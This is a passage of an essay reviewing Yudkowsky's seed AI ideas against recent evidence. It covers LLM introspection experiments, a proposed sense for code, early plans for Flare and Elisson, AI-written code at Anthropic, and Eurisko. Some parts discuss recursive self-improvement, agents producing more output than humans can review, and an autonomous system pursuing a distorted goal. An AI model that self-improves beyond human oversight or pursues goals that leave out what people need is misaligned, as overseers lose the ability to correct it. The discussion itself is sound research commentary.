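In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026, first released in 2025) tested whether a model can notice changes to its own activations. He recorded the model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for "bread". He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before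 using the word and then named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections did not make it say yes to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable.

Lindsey also found a slight ability to edit. When he told models to think about aquariums while writing out an unrelated sentence, their activations shifted towards the pattern for aquariums. The shift was smaller, but still present, when he told them not to think about aquariums.

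It is less clear what the models were detecting. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B detected an injection in 54% of trials at the best layer, but named the right concept in at most 14% of trials at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". It was also rather suggestible under injection. At one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these at that setting, so the injections do seem to produce a real signal, but mostly one that something is odd.

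*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials to tests of whether models can detect concepts injected into their activations. In the added trials, the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, and its activations were not altered. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large could pass many of these tests without anything like the reflection that some programming languages support.

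*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a more complicated mechanism in the open model Gemma 3 27B. Some features respond to the disturbance and suppress others that make the model answer "no" by default. The ability to detect the disturbance appears only after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers suspected that this training was also suppressing detection, because it teaches models to refuse requests and to deny having inner states. When they removed the pattern of activity behind refusals, detection at one setting rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Partial understanding of a model had led to an edit that greatly improved one of its abilities, as the seed AI argument requires, but that understanding came from people studying the model from outside.

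Other experiments also suggest that models contain more information about themselves than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-weight Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with hardly any increase in false alarms.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a much more negative result. Across more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models, none detected better than chance whether someone had altered its computation. Yet in the two models where Ferrara trained a simple classifier on the activations, the classifier was right 75% and 96% of the time. A model trained specifically for the task got all 200 test trials right. Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion weights, and the kinds of alteration were different, so this does not refute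 the results from larger models, but it shows that information can be present in a network and still not reach its answers.

Rubin and colleagues watched this gap narrow during training. They altered OLMo 3's activations for one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one it was. Early in training, a simple classifier found the sentence 98% of the time, while the model guessed at random. By the end of pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text, the classifier was at 99% and the model at 90%. However, the model's score fell to 38% when they made the change six layers further in. The classifier also beat chance on an untrained network with random weights, so locating a disturbance may not require much self-knowledge.

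Introspection would matter most to a seed AI if it let the AI understand itself better than outsiders could. The evidence on this is mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds that a model trained to explain its own internal workings does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds no such advantage in predicting outward behaviour. When two small models were trained on the same facts about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Both findings could be right, since one concerns internal workings and the other concerns behaviour. If outsiders do turn out to understand an AI as well as it understands itself, a seed AI could still improve, but it could use another system's analysis just as well as its own.

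Even a model that scored perfectly on these tests would be far from reading its own design. Someone who feels dizzy has learned something true about their body, but not how the inner ear works. In Yudkowsky's third epoch, an AI has to connect a weakness in its thinking to the algorithm responsible, and none of the introspection experiments tested anything like that. The experiments also used models that are no longer the strongest. The most capable models Lindsey tested performed best, so newer ones may well do better.

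### Improving a successor instead

A defender of seed AI can accept nearly all of this and reply that an AI doesn't need to understand its weights. The people who improve language models don't understand the weights either. They change the training code or data, train a new model and check whether it is better.

An AI could do the same. Suppose it reads its own training code and suspects that the program should adjust the weights in larger steps early on and smaller steps later. It trains two small networks, one with the current schedule and one with the new one, and the new one works better. It then uses the new schedule to train a larger successor, which is a slightly better researcher. The successor reads the same few hundred lines of code and finds an improvement its predecessor missed. This is recursive self-improvement, even though no one has worked out what any individual weight does.

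This reply works as a defence of recursive self-improvement, but it is weaker as a defence of Yudkowsky's original claim because it gives up much of what made that claim distinctive. Like Good's ultraintelligent machine, which needed no knowledge of itself, the AI in the example is designing another AI. It happens to share its training code with its successor, but it didn't use direct access to its own thoughts, and any equally skilled AI, or a human, could have made the same suggestion.

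The AI also falls short of Yudkowsky's fourth epoch. It understands the code and can measure how intelligent the result is, but it doesn't understand the thought processes in between. It therefore relies on testing, much as Sotala's digital mind would test its altered copies. Yudkowsky complained that evolution can only test whole organisms, and a training run likewise tests a whole network. The AI still has a large advantage over evolution, because it can have reasons for its changes and can make several interdependent changes at once.

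Self-understanding could still help such an AI choose which changes to try. If it could trace a recurring mistake to a mechanism in its weights, and the mechanism to some part of its training data, it could correct the data with much less guesswork. Barez and colleagues survey early methods for both steps. They also cover ways to train networks that are easier to read from the start, for instance by forcing most of the weights to zero, which would bring back some of the readable design that Sotala assumed. Self-understanding is more useful when each test takes more time and hardware. An AI that can test an idea in an hour on one chip can make progress even if most of its guesses are wrong, but it has a strong reason to find out how its own mind works if each test takes months and a large data centre.

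## A built-in sense for code

In 2002 Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex, the part of the brain that turns signals from the eyes into edges, surfaces and objects. Such a painter could produce a picture by calculating where each dot of paint should go, but the work would be slow and full of mistakes that a sighted person would spot at once. Yudkowsky thought that people write programs in much this way, and that programs are fragile as a result. Human ancestors needed to see predators but never needed to understand code, so people have to read code with general reasoning. Yudkowsky planned to give an AI the sense for code that people lack, which he called the codic modality.

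### Seeing code before writing it

Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in the mailing-list post *What is a codic cortex?* that he intended the analogy with vision to be exact. When a person looks at a knife, the visual cortex detects a line of contrast, then an edge, then sharpness, and the rest of the mind works out whether sharpness is useful. A codic cortex would likewise see code but not write it. It would detect simple features and build more complicated ones from them, up to qualities such as modularity (how cleanly a program divides into separate parts), without treating any of them as a goal.

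His example was a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A human reads it line by line, notices the conditions and the places where the program calls itself, and eventually infers that the program is searching through possible games. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of how the lines produce the whole and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does. An AI with a codic modality would see all the code and its higher-level features at once, as far as its working memory allowed, and could then connect those features with the concept of tic-tac-toe. Only after that could it start from the idea of the game and form a mental image of code that plays it.

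Yudkowsky also suggested how an AI might form such perceptions. Take a two-line function that looks up a phone number:

```
entry = find(directory, name)
return entry.number
```

The first line produces a pointer, which is the memory address of the matching entry. If the name isn't in the directory, `find` returns a null pointer, which points to nothing. The function doesn't check for this, so the program will usually crash when the second line tries to read a number there.

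A program could record "no check for null" as a fact, but Yudkowsky thought that was still "too crystalline to be a true perception". One alternative was to simulate each line on, say, a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones. For the phone function, the hundred might be mostly real names, plus a few that are missing from the directory. The thousand would be strings of random letters, nearly all of them missing. If the pointer were null for 10 of the hundred and 998 of the thousand, the AI would perceive the second line as one that usually works on sensible names and almost always crashes on random strings. If a programmer added a check, the same runs would show no null pointer reaching that line.

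Neither result shows whether the function is faulty. That depends on whether the rest of the program ever looks up a missing name, which the AI has to work out by reasoning. Eleven hundred runs also prove little, since they would almost certainly miss a fault that one input in a billion triggers. They give the AI a quick impression from which to start reasoning.

Optimizing compilers detect some of the same features, and so do decompilers, which turn machine code back into something like source code. Yudkowsky denied that either is a codic cortex, because a sense exists within a larger mind and helps it form concepts. He gave a similar answer about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. As he understood its design, Deep Blue examined features of individual boards but would never detect a pattern that recurred across its whole tree of possible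 moves. It also played superb chess unaided, whereas a sense can do nothing on its own. He added that Kasparov had no chess cortex either, only an ordinary visual cortex and extremely powerful concepts about what he saw. That example is a little awkward for the proposal, since it suggests that good concepts can achieve a lot without a dedicated sense.

By 2002 Yudkowsky had four kinds of code in mind for the modality to perceive:

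- a simplified language for teaching the AI basic concepts;
- any internal languages that the AI's mental processes use;
- the programming language of the AI's own source code;
- the machine code of its hardware.

He concluded that an AI with such a sense might beat humans at programming before it reached human-level general intelligence, because it "is native to the world of programming, and a human is not". If he was right, a seed AI could surpass its programmers at improving its code while still less intelligent than they were in most other ways.

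### The two Fibonacci programs

In the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds a number by calling itself to get the previous two, while an iterative program starts at the beginning and computes each number in turn in a loop. The two programs look quite different. Yudkowsky advised anyone designing a codic modality to ask which features it would have to extract to perceive them as "the same piece of code".

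He was thinking of how people see a chess pawn. If someone tilts the pawn slightly, every receptor in the viewer's eye may receive a different signal, but the viewer still sees the same pawn at a new angle. He hoped a codic modality could let an AI see two very different code listings as one algorithm in two "orientations".

A seed AI would still have to notice the orientation. To find the fortieth Fibonacci number, the simple recursive program calls itself more than 200 million times because it keeps recalculating the same smaller numbers, while the loop needs about forty additions. The analogy allows for this, since people see the tilt as well as the pawn, so the modality has to register both what a program is meant to do and how it does it.

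Code is also probably a poor fit for this kind of perception. Vision works by discarding detail. One patch of a white wall is much like the next, so the brain loses nothing important by registering a single white surface. Code has far less repetition, and tiny details matter. If a one-character slip makes the loop stop a step early, the program returns the wrong number nearly every time, but it still looks like a Fibonacci program. Programmers have competed in the Underhanded C Contest to write malicious code that looks innocent. Rice's theorem also rules out an infallible test of whether any two programs do the same job.

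Yudkowsky partly answered these objections with a comparison to vision. Only the light receptors in the eye work on every possible image. The rest of the visual system relies on regularities of the ordinary world and would be useless on random static. He therefore warned that a modality able to handle all possible code equally well was probably extracting the wrong information. A code modality would only need to handle the orderly code that people and AIs actually write. This addresses the theoretical limit fairly well, but it does less about the one-character slip, which slower reasoning or a test would still have to catch.

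In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a single representation can capture both a program's purpose and its method. They tested 14 embedding models, which are neural networks that turn a program into a list of numbers so that similar programs get similar lists. They gave each model a solution to a programming-contest problem and checked whether the ten closest matches in other languages included a solution to the same problem. The model CodeR succeeded 99.6% of the time. When they checked instead for another program by the same author, to test sensitivity to how people write, CodeR succeeded only 48.1% of the time. Llama-Embed-8B showed the reverse pattern, scoring 14.2% for purpose and 97.3% for authorship. The correlation between the two scores across the 14 models was −0.93.

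Sun and colleagues conclude that a universal representation of code remains out of reach, but their data are somewhat more encouraging. When they trained small classifiers to extract information from the lists, the correlation weakened to −0.47. The lists from one model, Doubao-Large, were the best on average for identifying which kinds of algorithm a program used, and they still identified authors with a score of about 0.92 out of 1. So one list can hold a good deal of both kinds of information, even if a simple similarity measure brings out only one.

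*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on Yudkowsky's question, using a recursive and a looping Fibonacci program as an illustration. When given two contest programs that might use different algorithms, the models correctly judged whether they were equivalent 67.3% of the time on average, and 84.2% at best. Guessing would score 50%. The average was 76.4% when equivalent programs differed only in their variable names. The models also tended to mistake a difference in appearance for a difference in behaviour. Among pairs of programs for graphics chips, OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 90.5% of those that behaved differently but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but they show how easily a system that is good at code can fail to recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing.

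### Whether programming needs its own organ

The Foresight Institute blog post *Singularity and the codic cortex* objects that programming is "AI-complete", meaning that a machine would need general intelligence to do it. Simple programs already handle the bookkeeping well. The hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding the program's subject. Someone writing software to schedule nurses has to know how hospitals work, and a sense for code will not help with that. The author also points out that people already get better at programming without any change to their brains, because better languages and ideas let them do in a few lines what once took a box of punched cards.

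The post also argues that because the average human knows nothing about how an AI works, a human-level AI might not know either. To improve its own code significantly, it would have to outdo a whole field of specialists.

This argument gives good reason to think a sense for code would not be enough, but Yudkowsky had already called an isolated sense helpless. It gives less reason to think the sense would be of little use, since a sighted painter still needs ideas but has much more time for them than a painter who must calculate every dot.

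The history of language models supports part of the objection. According to the post, research on automatic programming collapsed in the 1980s because nobody could build a system that understood a customer's description in English. Language models learned to understand English and to program through the same training, which suggests that programming does draw on broad knowledge. But their programming ability has run ahead of their general intelligence, as Yudkowsky said it might. They became useful programmers well before they could do everything else that people do, and by late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This happened without anyone designing a codic modality for them.

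### What models learn from code alone

A language model might predict code from surface patterns alone, so researchers look for deeper knowledge with probes, simple classifiers like those Rubin and colleagues trained on OLMo 3's activations. *AST-Probe* (2022) recovered the grammatical structure of programs from language models' activations much more accurately than from baselines such as a network with random weights.

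In *How Language Models Understand Nullability*, Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern (2025) of the research group dmodel looked in language models for the feature from Yudkowsky's example, whether a value can be null. They tested models on 15 small programs. The models learned to handle null values within a short stretch of code before they learned to follow them through a whole program. Larger models with more training also developed an internal representation of the property, which a probe could read wherever a program used a variable.

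A model could learn all this without learning what a program does when it runs. Jin and Rinard (2023) tested for that in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, using programs that control a robot on a grid of 64 squares. The robot's language had five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text showed five starting grids with their finishing grids, followed by a program that turned each start into its finish. The texts never showed where the robot was between start and finish. After training on 500,000 programs, a small language model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

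Jin and Rinard then probed the model's activations while it wrote. A simple probe could read the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle stood in front of it, with a combined accuracy of 79%. However, if the activations held only a list of the commands so far, the probe itself could have learned to work out the robot's state from those commands.

To check, they changed what the commands meant, so that "turn right" might move the robot forward, and calculated where it would have gone. They then trained a new probe to read these alternative positions from the same activations. If the activations contained only a list of commands, the new probe should have done as well as the original, but its accuracy was 67%, about 12 points lower. The gap shrank to 6 points with a more powerful probe, so some of the original score probably did come from the probe itself. Still, the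 model seems to have represented part of what its commands did, despite having learned only from text. The programs were very short and had no loops or branches, so the result doesn't show whether a model of this kind would represent something like recursion.

### Training on running programs

Meta has come closest to carrying out Yudkowsky's suggestion. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the values of their variables after each line. Some inputs came from another language model and others from fuzzing, which feeds a program many automatically generated, often random, inputs. This mix resembles Yudkowsky's typical and random inputs. The team then trained the Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights, to predict these records along with ordinary text.

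To find out how much the records helped, the team trained several smaller models on different mixtures of data. Adding the records raised the models' accuracy at predicting a short program's output from 44.6% to 73.9%. It made no real difference on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, with scores of 18.6% without the records and 18.4% with them. Adding recordings of AI agents editing files and running commands as they worked on software raised that score to 22.1%.

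This result is probably the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a codic modality. The models became far better at working out what code does but did not get better at fixing it. This may be because a model can run the code while repairing it, so it has less need to predict the result. The models were also small and failed most of the repairs regardless of how they were trained, so they may have lacked other skills needed to benefit from a better sense of code.

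The finished model's errors suggest that a designed sense could still have advantages. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, had the model work out the result of five operations in a row. It was right every time on numbers, lists and other simple data, but only 25% of the time on strings of text. Rahmani attributes the errors to the way language models receive text, in chunks whose boundaries depend on the neighbouring characters. The model receives "-." as a single chunk when it stands alone but not when it occurs inside "a-.-.b", so it fails to split the text there. Yudkowsky had recommended that the lowest level, or retina, of an artificial sense use essentially the same data structures as the environment it perceives, which would have avoided the problem.

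Long runs were difficult for a different reason. When the model had to track five variables through repeated swaps, it usually went wrong by misstating the next command, which made everything after that wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps.

### No special sense, or a learned one

Programming may never have required a special sense. The same network processes Python, contracts and poetry, and extra training in predicting execution did not make Meta's small models better at repairing code. Perhaps language models, like Kasparov, have powerful concepts that rest on a general-purpose sense.

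The other reading is that training produced something like a codic modality without anyone designing it. The probes detected grammar, null values and the effects of commands inside networks trained mainly to predict text. Such a network can also take in a whole program at once, up to a length limit, an ability Yudkowsky had listed among the advantages over a human reader. He defined a sensory modality by its function within a larger mind, so it shouldn't matter whether programmers or training created it.

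The evidence favours a learned but patchy sense for code. It is not conclusive, because finding a representation does not show that the model needs it. Jin and Rinard found that their probe's accuracy and the model's ability to write correct programs rose together in the second half of training, but they did not remove the representation to see whether the model would lose that ability.

It matters a great deal for a seed AI that this sense comes from examples, because people have published an enormous amount of Python but almost no explanations of what happens inside particular neural networks. Of the four kinds of code on Yudkowsky's list, language models are therefore best at the programming languages people use and likely worst at the internal language of their own mental processes, which in a neural network means weights and activations. An AI could perhaps learn a sense for those too,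 but someone would first have to produce the examples, and experiments that train models to explain their own internal workings have only begun to do so.

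## The early stages, when programmers do most of the work

A seed AI starts out too weak to improve itself, so programmers have to improve it until it can help. In 1999 and 2000, Yudkowsky planned this stage as a sequence of software products, and in 2002 he described more generally how the work would pass from people to the AI.

### From Flare to Elisson

Yudkowsky made the first plan by working backwards from the finished seed AI to something a few programmers could begin at once. He ended up with two lines of software: a programming language called Flare and a series of AI programs called Aicore. They would gradually merge and supply the material for Elisson, the seed AI he had described in 1998.

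Flare was meant to make programs easy to annotate. In most languages, the compiler ignores the comments programmers write beside their code. Flare would store programs and their data in XML, a text format in which every item has a label and anyone can attach more labels. For example, one AI tool could attach a note to the function that looks up a phone number and crashes if the name is missing, saying that the entry may be null. Another tool could later find the note and warn the programmer. Yudkowsky had over half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he accused himself of "aggravated vaporware" for announcing it.

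The first Aicore, nicknamed Chrystalyn, would be a stripped-down Elisson. Programmers would write its domdules by hand, give it knowledge it could not learn, and leave in parts that it could neither understand nor change. Yudkowsky hoped it would at least match Lenat's Eurisko. It would do mundane work such as spotting bugs and translating programs between languages. Later versions would exchange useful rules of thumb through a "Planetary AI Pool", though he worried that the pool would collect all its interesting results in the first two days and then stall.

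After a few years of this, he expected the tools to understand programs well enough to translate any language into Flare and Flare into fast machine code. He called this stage the self-optimizing compiler, an idea he credited to Dan Clemmensen. An ordinary compiler only turns source code into machine code, which no longer shows what the programmer had in mind. The self-optimizing compiler would also translate machine code back into source code with comments and sensible names. An AI could then read its own program straight from the computer's memory and understand all of it. The compiler would also speed up an AI written in heavily annotated Flare, which would otherwise run "like molasses".

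Yudkowsky thought a seed AI needed this ability, but he didn't think it was enough. In Aicore Three, the next AI program in the plan, domdules would learn to link up with one another, and the program might replace much of its own code with versions it had generated itself. He called all this "necessary, but not sufficient". He expected Aicore Three, much like the compiler, to produce clever coding tricks but no scientific research or philosophical conversation. To make a mind more intelligent, somebody has to think of something new for it to do, and he doubted that Aicore Three would have the necessary "spark of creativity". He wasn't sure, so he wanted it to have almost all the safety precautions of a real AI.

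To make Elisson, which was supposed to have the spark, its builders would take the best Aicore, undo the remaining shortcuts, and give it the goal of "better thinking", meaning better ways to represent, predict and manipulate reality. This part of the plan is rather thin. Yudkowsky wrote that self-invention was "only a short step" beyond full self-understanding. He reasoned that a search through all possible designs would in theory find new ones, so a mind that understood searching should be able to find them in practice. But there are far too many possible designs to search, just as there are too many strings of code.

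Yudkowsky guessed that Chrystalyn would need at least four years to attract many users and hoped to finish everything else in six more, though he warned that all such figures were wild guesses. He marked much of the plan obsolete after July 2000 but kept it as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder than he expected, and nobody ever built Elisson.

### Small parts first

In 2002 Yudkowsky considered what a barely intelligent AI could contribute to its own construction. He conceded a "chicken-and-egg limit". Until the main parts of the system work together, it can use only the intelligence of the separate parts. Even the complete system will be very weak at first, and the weaker it is, the smaller the parts of itself it can understand. So it would have to begin with small parts, and programmers would have to supply a clear measure of success for each.

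Suppose the AI is improving a routine that retrieves memories. The programmers define a score that rewards the routine for speed and for returning memories that prove useful. The AI tries thousands of small changes and keeps those that raise the score. It needs to know very little about what memory is for, because the programmers have built that knowledge into the score. People do this kind of work badly because it bores them, so even a primitive design ability could help. Yudkowsky thought a weak AI would have the same trouble understanding any other complex system as it has understanding itself.

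Once the AI has improved the memory routine, the routine is partly the AI's own work. Yudkowsky called this self-encapsulation. If the programmers later make the AI better at reasoning, it can improve the routine again, so their one change brings a second benefit. While the AI has worked on only a few small parts, these extra gains are tiny compared with what the programmers achieve directly. They grow as the AI takes over more of the system and works at deeper levels. Improving its expertise in some subject takes the least intelligence, improving the general talents behind that expertise takes more, and improving the subsystems that produce those talents takes the most.

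Yudkowsky also divided development into four epochs by how much of the improvement comes from people and how much from the AI:

1. The AI can optimize code about as well as a compiler. A programmer working with it achieves no more than a programmer with an ordinary compiler.
2. The AI understands a handful of components and improves them. Its work shows how far the project has come but doesn't noticeably speed it up.
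3. The AI does a significant share of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity.
4. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement. The programmers are better at it, or have more time for it because there are many of them or because the AI is slow.

He ended the list there, though he named the next two epochs, one in which the AI contributes as much as the people and then one in which it contributes more.

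Programmers must still do the hard work of building general intelligence. Yudkowsky insisted that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He also warned against assuming that early progress would be exponential, like the growth of human culture, because a young seed AI is weak at improving itself. He acknowledged one exception, since evolution produced general intelligence without having any itself. In theory an unintelligent program might do the same, but he could see no way to give such a program anything like human morals.

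This warning applies to much of his own first plan. In 2002 he described "tool-level AI" as "highly overrated" as a step towards more complex AI. He used the term for programs whose behaviour programmers specify directly, or which learn in a single subject by fixed methods. The hand-written Chrystalyn, with its separate module for each subject, was close to tool-level AI.

### What the laboratories report

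Leading AI laboratories now use their models to help build the next ones. Much of the public data on this comes from Anthropic, which sells the models it reports on, so the data warrants some caution.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote only a few percent of the code added to the company's codebase before February 2025. That month, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run programs itself. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the added code. Some engineers had already stopped writing code altogether. In January, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any for more than two months.

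The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up the work. If an engineer spends a third of the day typing code and an AI takes over all the typing, the AI writes 100% of the code, but the engineer gets at most 1.5 times as much done. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the share had reached 90%, and argues that this would be less impressive than it sounds.

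Anthropic is also cautious about its own productivity figures. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. There is still little doubt about the upward trend, since the 132 engineers and researchers Anthropic (2025) surveyed in August 2025 were already getting a lot more done.

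Claude is strongest at the kind of job Yudkowsky had in mind for a young seed AI, which is work on a small part with a fixed measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't mean real training runs became 52 times faster, but the comparison with a person is hard to dismiss. Claude is also good at tedious work. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

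Claude is less reliable at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

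In one project, Claude agents did nearly all the work of studying whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model can do. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of the gap, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

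Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, proposes that laboratories publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of that work at Anthropic. That figure is closer to what Yudkowsky's epochs describe than any count of lines of code, though its meaning depends heavily on how the company distinguishes leading from assisting.

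### Where the epochs fit and where they don't

The third epoch describes early 2026 well. One Anthropic employee said that people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds a similar division in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

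By late 2026, the fourth epoch looks like the closer match. If Claude leads a quarter of the research, it is starting to make the same kinds of improvement as human researchers, though they are still better at choosing a direction. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, which would be beyond the last epoch on Yudkowsky's list.

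Measurements of speed don't settle which epoch it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal staff reports that AI speeds up their own work about twelvefold. But an AI that only carried out human ideas very quickly could produce the same acceleration. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell whether humans or AI are supplying the ideas.

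The epochs fit less well in other ways. They depend on an AI having one overall standing relative to its programmers, but Claude already beats skilled people at speeding up training code and usually loses to a researcher who has chosen well. Yudkowsky also thought that the programmers might stay ahead because they had more time, but at Anthropic the humans are short of time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People can therefore set the direction and still lose track of what the agents are doing. Anthropic now has Claude review code too, and estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site.

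Self-encapsulation has also gone differently from what seed AI proposals described. Claude is now partly the cause of most of Anthropic's new code, but a model's abilities are mostly in its weights. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists five things a self-improving system could change: its weights, training data, objective, architecture and code. Models already affect their successors' weights indirectly by helping to write the successors' training data and judge their answers. In December 2025, Weston and Foerster thought that AI redesigning its own architecture and rewriting its own code was still at an early stage. After a Claude model improves the training code, any second round of improvement also has to wait for the next model.

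Yudkowsky's warning about shortcuts has proved more accurate than his account of the epochs. Language models gained broad abilities through training methods that people devised, and only afterwards could they do much of the work on AI. Even the discarded plan was right that AI would spread first as a tool for programmers, and such tools now help to build the models they run on.

### Co-improvement

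Yudkowsky treated the period when programmers do most of the work as a stage to get through. Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, would rather keep people involved in the research. They propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI specifically to do research with people, and people and AI make each other more capable. Laboratories made models good at programming by measuring that skill and training for it. Weston and Foerster want laboratories to do the same for research collaboration, including finding problems, planning experiments and working out why something failed.

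Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI would make faster progress by doing research together than people would by trying to build an AI that improves itself alone. Major advances have taken researchers a great deal of effort and many dead ends. One example is the combination of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, with the neural network AlexNet. People and AI are currently good at quite different things, so together they should find the next advance sooner. Weston and Foerster also think collaboration would be safer, because people who take part at every step have more chances to correct the course of the research. An autonomous system with the goal of "solving AI" might pursue a version of that goal that leaves out what people need.

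The claim about speed depends on whether people's contributions outweigh the delays they cause. Anthropic's test of next steps suggests that good human judgement is still worth waiting for. But Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI comes incrementally, from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already very good at that. Human checks also take longer as agents produce more than anyone can read.

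Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and they expect co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Yet they also want people always to be a necessary part of decision-making. It is hard to see how people could remain necessary to the research itself if AI eventually does every part of it better. They would slow it down, and safety would be the only reason to keep them involved. A laboratory that kept them would then need some assurance that its rivals were doing the same.

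## Eurisko and the objection that self-improvement is circular

The feedback premise is that an AI's understanding of its own design leads to changes that make it better at finding further changes. Douglas Lenat tried something like this with his program Eurisko years before anyone spoke of seed AI. Yudkowsky called Eurisko the only attempt at "a true artificial mind" and thought it had done "pretty well". Eurisko improved some of its own rules, but the improvements did not continue, and people who studied it disagreed about why.

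### From AM to Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, a mathematical discovery program that Lenat wrote for his doctorate and presented in 1976. AM started with elementary ideas about sets and lists, plus 243 heuristics for exploring them. Haase (1987), who rebuilt parts of both programs at MIT, explained in *Discovery Systems* how some of the heuristics worked. One told AM to create a new concept whenever some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another. AM found that some sets of factors were pairs, made those pairs a concept, and looked for the numbers they came from. This gave it the prime numbers, such as 7, whose only factors are 1 and 7. Another heuristic led AM to try addition on primes alone, and from the sums it proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had known about primes and the conjecture for centuries,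 but Lenat had not put either into the program.

AM stored the definition of each concept as a short piece of code in Lisp, a programming language, and made new concepts by altering the code. For example, the code for "set of sets" checks that something is a set whose members are all sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it had a definition of "list of lists". Lenat argued in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM had succeeded because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. Many useful mathematical ideas are very short in Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another. But as AM built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful.

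Lenat concluded that the program needed to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. The obvious method was to apply the heuristics to one another, but for years the results were terrible. Each heuristic consisted of two pieces of Lisp code, one for when to act and one for what to do. Some pieces ran to more than a page, and a small change to that much code usually breaks it.

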